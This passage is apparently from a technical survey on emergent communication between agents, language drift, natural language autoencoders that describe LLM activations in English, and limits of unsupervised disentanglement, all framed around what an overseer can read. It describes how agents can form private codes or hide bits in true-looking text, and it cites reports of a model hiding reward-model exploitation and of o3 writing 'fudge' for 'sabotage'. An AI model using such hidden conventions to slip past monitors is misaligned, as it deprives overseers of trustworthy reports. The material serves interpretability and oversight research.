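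The questioner has to identify one of 16 combinations, which takes 4 bits, so the last version left no spare capacity. That can't fully explain why the language became compositional, because there are about 20 trillion ways to assign 16 two-symbol answers to 16 combinations, and most of them aren't compositional. Kottur and colleagues also erased the answerer's memory between rounds, so it couldn't use a symbol differently in the second round. They changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

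### Long messages with little information

In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found that agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs. The agents had to communicate 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, and the sender could use up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, including an end marker. Its messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each input occurred, compared with 3.7 letters for English words and 2.3 symbols for the most efficient code.

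The sender is not penalized for long messages, and they help the receiver, because even an untrained receiver represents long messages more distinctly than short ones. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average message length fell to 7.2 symbols, and common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones.

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) tested which symbols mattered by replacing them one at a time with random ones. Only 11% of the replacements changed the receiver's answer. The other symbols may still have carried information, because these agents often repeat a symbol many times, and replacing one copy leaves the others intact.

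Such messages can carry about 153 bits, but the sender receives only the input, which has an entropy of about 7.5 bits. In a larger system, where the sender might have access to much more information, the same messages could carry over 140 additional bits.

### Do agents send more than the task needs?

Agents don't always use a channel's spare capacity. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave the sender an 8-bit number (0 to 255) and the receiver some of its bits in advance. The receiver had to output the whole number. The sender's single symbol came from a list of 1,024 and could carry 10 bits, so if the receiver lacked three bits, the sender could send only those three or all eight.

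In training runs where the agents learned the game, their messages usually carried little more information than the task required. The same was true when the agents sorted pairs of handwritten digits into anywhere from 2 to 100 groups. When messages carried more than necessary early in training, the excess shrank as training continued. Kharitonov and colleagues think this happens partly because it is hard to keep two agents coordinated on a complicated code. The effect was stronger when training imitated discrete symbols more closely.

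A discrete interface also made it harder for the agents to memorise accidental details. When the researchers gave every training image a random label, networks connected by continuous values learned nearly all the labels within 150 passes through the data, while a pair with a nearly discrete interface had learned fewer than 20% after 200 passes.

This is some of the best evidence that a narrow interface can carry little more information than its task requires, even without a penalty on the excess. The exception was when the receiver already had all eight bits. The task then required no communication, but the sender's messages still carried considerable information about the number. Shuffling the messages barely affected the receiver's accuracy, which means it was ignoring them, so removing the extra information wouldn't have improved performance in training.

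*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) also qualifies the finding. It compared many emergent codes and found a correlation of 0.57 between accuracy and entropy, but it didn't find that entropy was strictly minimised.

A code that carries few bits may also be harder to read. Kharitonov and colleagues use their result to explain the noise experiment. Naming one of about 500 kinds of object takes 9 bits, while comparing the brightness of two pictures takes only a few. If training favours simple codes, it favours comparing brightness, even though an overseer would understand object names much more easily.

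### Does the receiver use the message?

Measuring the information in a message isn't enough to establish communication, because the receiver may ignore the message. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained agents on simple games in which each agent chose an action and a table determined the payoffs. Some agents sent messages that predicted their own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Speaker consistency, a common measure of the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, would indicate communication even in these cases.

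The mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action can also be misleading. Suppose agent 1 always announces its move truthfully, and the payoffs change at random every round. Agent 2 relies on the announcement, but the best reply to "I'll play 1" is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2. Averaged over all rounds, the message seems unrelated to the reply.

Lowe and colleagues therefore keep the situation fixed, try every possible message, and calculate how the receiver's choice would change. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, is the average over situations of

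Σ p(m) p(a|m) log₂ [p(a|m) / p(a)],

where p(m) is the probability that the sender sends message m in that situation, and p(a|m) is the probability that the receiver then takes action a. The measure is zero if the receiver ignores the message. In the example above it is positive, because the announcement matters in each separate round.

The simplest version covers only the receiver's next action, so it would miss a message that the receiver stores and uses later. Trying every message also becomes impossible when messages are sentences.

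Removing the interface and seeing performance fall doesn't prove that the agents communicated through it either. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn, even if they never used it to communicate.

### Starting from English

A designer could avoid these invented codes by starting with agents that already use a human language. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested whether the language survives further training. One network translated French image captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. After training the networks separately, the researchers trained them together, rewarding the first network when the second gave a high probability to the correct German sentence.

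The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Further training | French to English | French to English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, rewarded for German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, rewarded for German and fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, also rewarded for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

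Training both networks to produce better German worked, but it badly degraded their English messages. This is language drift, in which agents keep using human words but change how they use them. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. From this message, the second network still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt. In one model, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where the human translation had "child", although no training text used the word that way.

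The reward for fluency came from a language model trained on ordinary English. This reward made the messages more grammatical, but some still lost part of their meaning, such as the jacket's colour. The picture reward measured how well the English matched the photograph that the caption described. With both rewards, the researchers no longer found words with swapped meanings like "punk".

### True sentences with private meanings

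Even a fluent and accurate message can have a meaning that only the agents share. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) calls this pragmatic drift. It differs from structural drift, which makes sentences ungrammatical, and semantic drift, in which words no longer match the picture well, such as "tree" used for the ground. In the paper's game, a sender described one of two similar cartoon scenes to a receiver that trained alongside it. The researchers then gave the same messages to people.

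| How the sender learned | Trained receiver correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Reward used only to choose among captions, best version for people | 83% | 86% |

The best method froze the captioning network after its initial training. That network generated 20 possible captions, and the reward trained only a separate component that chose one. The sender therefore couldn't alter the language itself, though it could still learn a private rule for choosing captions.

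To isolate this effect, Lazaridou and colleagues let the sender choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and true. When the reward trained only the component that chose a caption, people identified the target slightly more often than the trained receiver did, at 92% against 88%. When the reward also changed how both agents processed images, the receiver reached 96% and people fell to 88%. In one game, the sender chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the receiver picked correctly.

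The dataset has up to five captions per picture, so the choice of caption can carry up to 2.3 bits, and the receiver needs only one bit to pick between two pictures. An overseer could check that every caption is true and still miss that bit.

### How well the remedies work

A receiver that doesn't change can't learn a new convention, so Lazaridou and colleagues trained a receiver on good human captions and then froze it while the sender trained. People's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for the sender with the penalty and from 81% to 86% for one of the caption-choosing designs, but fell from 71% to 68% for another sender. The frozen receiver did better than people with every sender, by 1 to 12 percentage points, so some messages still worked better for the network than for a human.

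Another remedy gives private conventions less time to develop. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copy a pretrained "student" to make a "teacher" and train the teacher briefly on the task. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's messages for a limited number of steps, and the cycle repeats. A student with little time to learn should pick up the regular parts of a language more easily than its oddities. In a toy game with a known language, agents trained this way preserved the language better and won more games than agents trained on the task alone. They also outperformed agents trained on a mix of the task and examples of the original language.

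*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, found that the mixed method could collapse late in training and that the student-teacher method made the model worse at predicting human text. Combining the two methods reduced both problems in a translation game.

Agents can sometimes keep a human language without losing performance. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to describe their observations in a language defined by people and to understand such descriptions. These agents performed better than agents that invented their own codes, and they worked better with new partners.

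### Drift in language models

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that training language models together for a shared goal could push them towards private codes in the same way. Drift can also occur in a single model that writes out its reasoning before answering. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a check confirms its answer. On tasks new to the model, RLVR changed its language more than training on example texts did. Copies of the model trained on the same task with different random seeds also became less legible to each other, much like pairs of agents that settle on different conventions.

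The paper proves that drift has a finite upper limit when a model trains on examples but has no such limit under RLVR, and that one can't constrain drift under RLVR without constraining the expected reward. A constraint can still help in practice, as in the translation game, where rewarding fluent English improved the German. Real training often stops well short of the highest possible reward, and a constraint can lead it to a better solution. We also can't infer from the lack of an upper limit how far a particular model will drift.

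*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a protocol that lets agents depart from ordinary English but tests whether they use terms the same way. It cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. The protocol shows two agents the same events and certifies a term only if they rarely disagree about when it applies. The agents then base their decisions only on certified terms, and repeat the test later to detect drift. The protocol reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% between fine-tuned language models. Two agents that both used "punk" to mean "child" would still pass, so a human overseer would have to take the test too.

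## Natural language autoencoders: English text as the channel between two networks

Two translation networks that were trained together kept using English words but changed what some of the words meant. This is a serious problem if people read the English to find out what a model is computing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system for this purpose at the AI company Anthropic. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a language model's internal state in English. Each description is scored in training by how well a second network can rebuild the state from it.

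A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, called the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and outputs a vector. The setup resembles CycleGAN, with English text in place of the street map.

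Both copies learn to minimise the reconstruction error,

loss = average ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description of it, and R is the reconstructor. All activations are scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error because an error signal can't flow back through words. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

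Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

### Where the English comes from

The reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a person can read the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalizer without preparation writes nonsense, because the underlying model has never received an activation as an input. They therefore used a warm start, in which the Anthropic language model Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce each list from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start typically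 gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

During joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Σ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)],

where p(z) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to description z, and q(z) is the probability it gave after the warm start. Text that the warm-started verbalizer would almost never have written becomes expensive. The penalty applies equally to true and false descriptions.

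### How much 500 tokens can hold

The descriptions are under 500 tokens long. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so a description can carry at most about 8,600 bits. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model used in several of the experiments below, takes up about 57,000 bits (3,584 numbers at 16 bits each). But 8,600 bits is still nearly as much as the VQ-VAE needed for a recognisable photograph.

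Fluent English uses only part of this capacity. If a writer had eight equally good continuations at each token, 500 tokens would carry 1,500 bits. A private code would also need very little of the capacity. If a description had 100 places where either of two synonyms would sound equally natural, the choices between them could carry 100 bits without making the text look odd.

The limit prevented the verbalizer from copying out everything the model had read, because the researchers trained on activations from texts longer than 500 tokens. It still sometimes quoted whole sentences.

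### Evidence for reading the text at face value

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by changing the wording of descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code based on synonyms would be unlikely to survive translation, so the small drop is evidence against one.

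Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and expected to find a private dialect. Having an outside model reword the text typically did only 2% as much damage to the reconstruction as replacing the text with a description of a different activation. Shuffling the words did seven times as much damage as rewording. About one rewording in twenty did serious damage even though a judge had found its meaning unchanged, so the reconstruction still depends somewhat on exact wording.

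These tests detect codes in the wording but not in the claims. If the verbalizer always described sad texts as being about Portugal, "Portugal" would survive any faithful paraphrase or translation, and the reconstructor could still infer from it that the text was sad.

Better evidence comes from editing the text and observing the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference Δ between the two results:

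new h = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The reconstructor had evidently learned to encode the meaning of "mouse", but its output was not accurate enough to replace the original activation.

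The edit might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push of the same kind. The edit contained no number to copy, so this result is better evidence that the text described something the model was using. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

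NLAs have also helped researchers find a problem in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

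A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores AI answers, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, in both cases without access to the training data. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions may have come partly from information about the flaws already in its own weights rather than from the activation it was reading.

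Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that descriptions can reveal information a model doesn't report when asked. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the questions, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations must have contained the information, and the verbalizer put it into words that another reader could use.

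### False details that help the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that descriptions often include invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

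They also deleted individual claims to measure how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, probably because some false claims are useful too. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. For example, if a text concerns a Korean dynasty and the description names the wrong king, the reconstructor can still use the name to identify the dynasty.

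Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. Yet a language model that read only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which are wrong but have similar endings.

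When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen a flat rate in Claude models, but better reconstruction did not make the text more truthful in either case.

The reconstruction score can also fail to reward true information. Since activations have length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible average loss for a description z is

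2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that receive this description. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. "North or south" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but north and south average to zero, as do all four directions. The loss is 2 with or without the description, so training doesn't reward it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the text "north or south" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose north. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it still rewards a false claim if it helps remove the noise.

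Bazzani and Mossing used a language model during training to reward claims it could verify and penalise false ones. Doing this only for the last 50 training steps made the claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. They also found that when ordinary training went on too long, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstruction score was still rising.

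Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some early runs without the warm start degenerate into garbled text while the FVE went up. They think that enough further training would probably lead even a warm-started NLA to write in an unreadable code, though they haven't seen this happen.

### A warm start made of false statements

If the warm start supplies the English, it may also determine whether the descriptions are true. Denamganaï cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested this. The researchers asked Claude to write warm-start summaries containing only false statements, then trained an NLA in the usual way and compared it with one that had a normal warm start. Claude then judged what share of the claims in the final descriptions was plausible, given the text.

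| Warm start | FVE after joint training | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have nearly the same reconstruction scores, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training raised the false NLA's plausibility only slightly and cut the normal NLA's by almost two-thirds. Both figures are low compared with those for Anthropic's larger models, and the experiment used one small model and a reduced training set.

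The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true details. Claude's false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token affects the reconstruction far more than the rest. When the researchers kept only that paragraph of the normal summaries, the NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67.

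The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tended to describe recipes as shipping reports, a reconstructor trained on enough examples would learn to treat "shipping report" as "recipe". The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

Another of their tests helps explain which falsehoods survive. The researchers ended every warm-start summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and joint training removed it from all descriptions within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation carries no information about any of them, and it takes up space in a text of limited length. A false claim that changes with the input carries information, so training on the reconstruction score creates no pressure to remove it.

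### Swapping meanings without changing the score

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction proves only that a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, not that the description is true. Denamganaï proves a precise version of this. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be reversed, such as swapping "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and let the reconstructor undo it before reading. The rebuilt activation is

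R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

exactly as before. The same cancellation allowed CycleGAN to draw mirrored maps without penalty. Every score that depends only on the rebuilt activation stays the same, but a person who reads "trademark" now learns the opposite of what the text means to the reconstructor. So even a perfect FVE can't guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly.

The proof concerns what the reconstruction score can detect and doesn't predict that training will swap meanings. The KL penalty, which is separate from that score, discourages such a swap because the warm-started verbalizer would rarely have written "copyright" for a trademark case. In practice, then, the warm start and the penalty determine the convention. In the experiment with false summaries, the reconstruction score did little to correct a bad one.

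### Recognising a conversation and recognising the truth

Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones, using Anthropic's released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B (96 conversations) and Gemma-3-12B (93 conversations). For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A second language model, the judge, read the NLA's description and picked the account that followed from it. In an easier version of the test, the wrong options were accounts of other conversations.

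A rival may give itself away through awkward wording. To correct for this, Denamganaï also gave each reader the description of an unrelated conversation, called the resulting score the floor, and computed

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

The score is the share of wrong accounts that the reader ranks below the true one, with ties counting half. The judge reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, so the description closed 12% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The table gives the gains for Qwen. Each of the two reconstructors acted as a reader by comparing the vector it produced from the description with the vector it produced from each account.

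| Reader and what it read | Right conversation | True account among altered ones | Same, with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, full conversation | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| Judge, NLA description | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, NLA description | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, NLA description | 64% | 18% | 7% |

The descriptions were good enough to identify a conversation but gave little help in rejecting a false account of it. For Gemma, the judge's gains were 77% for finding the conversation and about 25% for finding the true account. Picking one option out of nine takes at most 3.2 bits in either test, so the difference comes from which information the descriptions contain. The description "a request for help with Python code" separates one conversation from most others but doesn't show whether the user wanted to sort grades or names. Training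 compares a rebuilt activation only with its original, so it never requires a description to rule out a false account that closely resembles the true one.

Some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation. A linear readout of Qwen's activations, which used no text, gained only 17% on the altered accounts and 5% after rewording. The near-perfect result from the full conversation is also partly due to how the rivals were selected, because Denamganaï had discarded those that fooled a judge reading that conversation.

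### A reader from outside the pair

The Qwen results do not support the explanation that the verbalizer and reconstructor performed poorly because they relied on a private convention. Such a convention should make Qwen's own reconstructor better at decoding the verbalizer's descriptions than a reconstructor that had never trained with it. Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's on the altered descriptions and was slightly better at finding the conversation.

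On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some conventions. When the true account was reworded, Gemma's reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Since both NLAs were poor at separating true from false accounts, private conventions can't be the main cause.

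*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed one claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Denamganaï reports that it got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the important claims in a released NLA's text. The reconstructor seems to respond much more to a claim's topic than to what the claim asserts.

### A fact that stayed in the activation

An overseer could check the accounts in these tests by reading the conversation. NLAs would be more valuable for facts that the conversation doesn't settle, such as why a model gave a particular answer. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had changed a model's answer. Both models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, for example that a Stanford professor favoured option D. The hint changed some answers, but in other cases it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look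 alike in both cases, and only a separate run without the hint can distinguish them.

A linear classifier trained on activations from just before the answer could partly distinguish the two cases, with AUCs on two sets of questions of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the more than 1,000 descriptions written at that point mentioned a hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%. The test covered only one position in the text and only models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

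Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, where the score stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's classifier shows that activations in the two models he tested contained at least some of this information. A description has room for thousands of bits, so it could easily include the single bit that records whether a hint changed the answer. But if that bit shifts the activation only slightly, omitting it increases the verbalizer's reconstruction error by almost nothing.

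## Named latent dimensions and the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

A natural language autoencoder could swap two words in all its descriptions without changing its reconstruction score. A numerical code has even more freedom, because a network can mix its dimensions as well as swap them. This is a problem for an overseer who reads each number in a module's output separately, for example taking the first as an object's size and the second as its colour.

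A code is disentangled if each of its dimensions responds to one factor, such as size, and hardly changes when the other factors do. Labelling factors by hand is expensive, so many researchers hoped that networks trained to compress and rebuild images would learn such codes without labels.

The best-known attempt is the β-VAE of Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. For each dimension of the code, an encoder outputs a mean and a spread. The model draws a random value from each of these distributions, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the values. Training maximises

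average log p(x|z) − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image x from the code z. The second penalises the encoder's distribution q for differing from a fixed distribution p, in which the dimensions are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising β above 1 reduces the information z carries about x and pushes the dimensions towards independence. On pictures of chairs, the β-VAE learned separate dimensions for viewing angle, width and leg style without labels. With β = 1, the model mixed width with the other two.

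Higgins and colleagues knew that independent dimensions needn't match real factors, but the two often did match. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) suggested why. The encoder can give each dimension its own level of precision, so if position needs more precision than size, giving each its own dimension is efficient. To test this, they limited the information a model could send about simple shapes and slowly raised the limit. The model sent only position at 4.5 bits, added size by about 10 bits and shape by 22, and included rotation by 34. But this model received the true factors as its input, so the test doesn't show that a network would find them in an image. The argument also doesn't favor horizontal and vertical position over two diagonal directions, because horizontal and vertical position matter equally.

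### A rotated code

Suppose that pictures of birds vary only in size s and brightness c, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A disentangled code sends s and c. Another code sends

a = 0.8s + 0.6c and b = −0.6s + 0.8c,

which is the same pair of numbers rotated by about 37 degrees.

| Bird | s | c | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bird | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
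| Larger, equally bright | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Same size, brighter | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Changing either factor changes both a and b, so the code is entangled. Yet a and b have the same joint distribution as s and c. Each has mean 0 and variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and their covariance is −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Because a and b are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent.

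The rotation also loses no information, because s = 0.8a − 0.6b and c = 0.6a + 0.8b. A decoder that starts with this calculation draws the same birds equally often. The reconstruction error and the number of bits sent stay the same, and so does the β-VAE's penalty if both dimensions are equally noisy. But an overseer who thinks that a represents size and raises it by 1 makes the bird 0.8 units larger and 0.6 units brighter.

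On its own, a gives 0.74 bits about size and 0.32 bits about brightness. Someone who knows the size s can calculate the brightness exactly as (a − 0.8s)/0.6. Testing a dimension by itself can therefore badly understate how much it reveals.

### The theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same freedom exists for any continuous distribution of independent factors, normal or not. Let z consist of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

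- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every output of f depends on every factor: ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile. The percentiles are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply these values by a matrix that rotates or reflects them and has no zero entries. They remain independent and standard normal, but each now depends on all the factors.
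4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

For example, two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.84 and 0.50. Step 2 turns these into 1 and 0, the rotation from the bird example turns those into 0.8 and −0.6, and step 4 gives 0.79 and 0.27.

Locatello and colleagues use the matrix I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a unit vector. The square of v's first entry is α, and the squares of its other entries are equal and sum to 1 − α. Every α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many. With two factors and α = 0.1, the matrix has the same entries as in the bird example, 0.8 and 0.6, except for some signs.

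Two worlds could produce the same images equally often even if the true factors are z in one and f(z) in the other. Images alone can't be used to distinguish the worlds, so any code a network learns from them must be entangled in at least one world. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data wouldn't help.

Statisticians had met this problem in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures, such as voices from several microphones. ICA can work if each mixture is a weighted sum and the signals aren't normally distributed, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that it fails when the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary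 Variables* (2018) explains that for any two measured variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height. Height would then qualify as one of the original signals, but starting from weight would make weight qualify instead. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which every dimension is mixed with every other.

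### Twelve thousand models

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that singles out the natural factors, and a network's design may happen to favour them. To test this in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. They compared six methods, including the β-VAE, at six penalty strengths each, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and other random choices in training.

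The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of this, a poor setting often scored higher than a good one when it had a luckier seed.

An overseer would need to recognise the lucky runs without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tried several measures that require no labels, such as reconstruction error, and found none reliable. Settings that had scored well on another set of images did at least as well as a random choice in 59% of trials, compared with 81% when the settings were chosen using the same images and the same score. Higgins and colleagues had proposed choosing β with some labelled data or by looking at the pictures, so their method also relied on a person's idea of the right factors.

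Most methods in the experiment made the randomly drawn values uncorrelated, but with most methods the encoder's means generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. This is a further problem for anyone who uses such a code as an interface, because people usually pass on the means without the random noise.

Different measures of disentanglement can also rank the same models differently. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer study of more than 14,000 models, describes two that looked about equally disentangled. The first scored higher on the mutual information gap (0.66 to 0.33), but the second scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 to 0.77).

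For each factor, the mutual information gap measures how much more the most informative dimension reveals than the second most informative, as a fraction of the factor's entropy. DCI disentanglement instead measures whether each dimension helps to predict only one factor. Suppose one dimension has 16 levels, one for each combination of four sizes and four colours, and the other dimensions carry no information. The mutual information gap is then 1, its maximum, even though the dimension contains both factors. An overseer who wants to know what else a labelled dimension contains therefore needs a score like DCI disentanglement.

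Work on such methods continues. For example, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses a loss that includes the β-VAE loss as a special case.

### What makes a code identifiable

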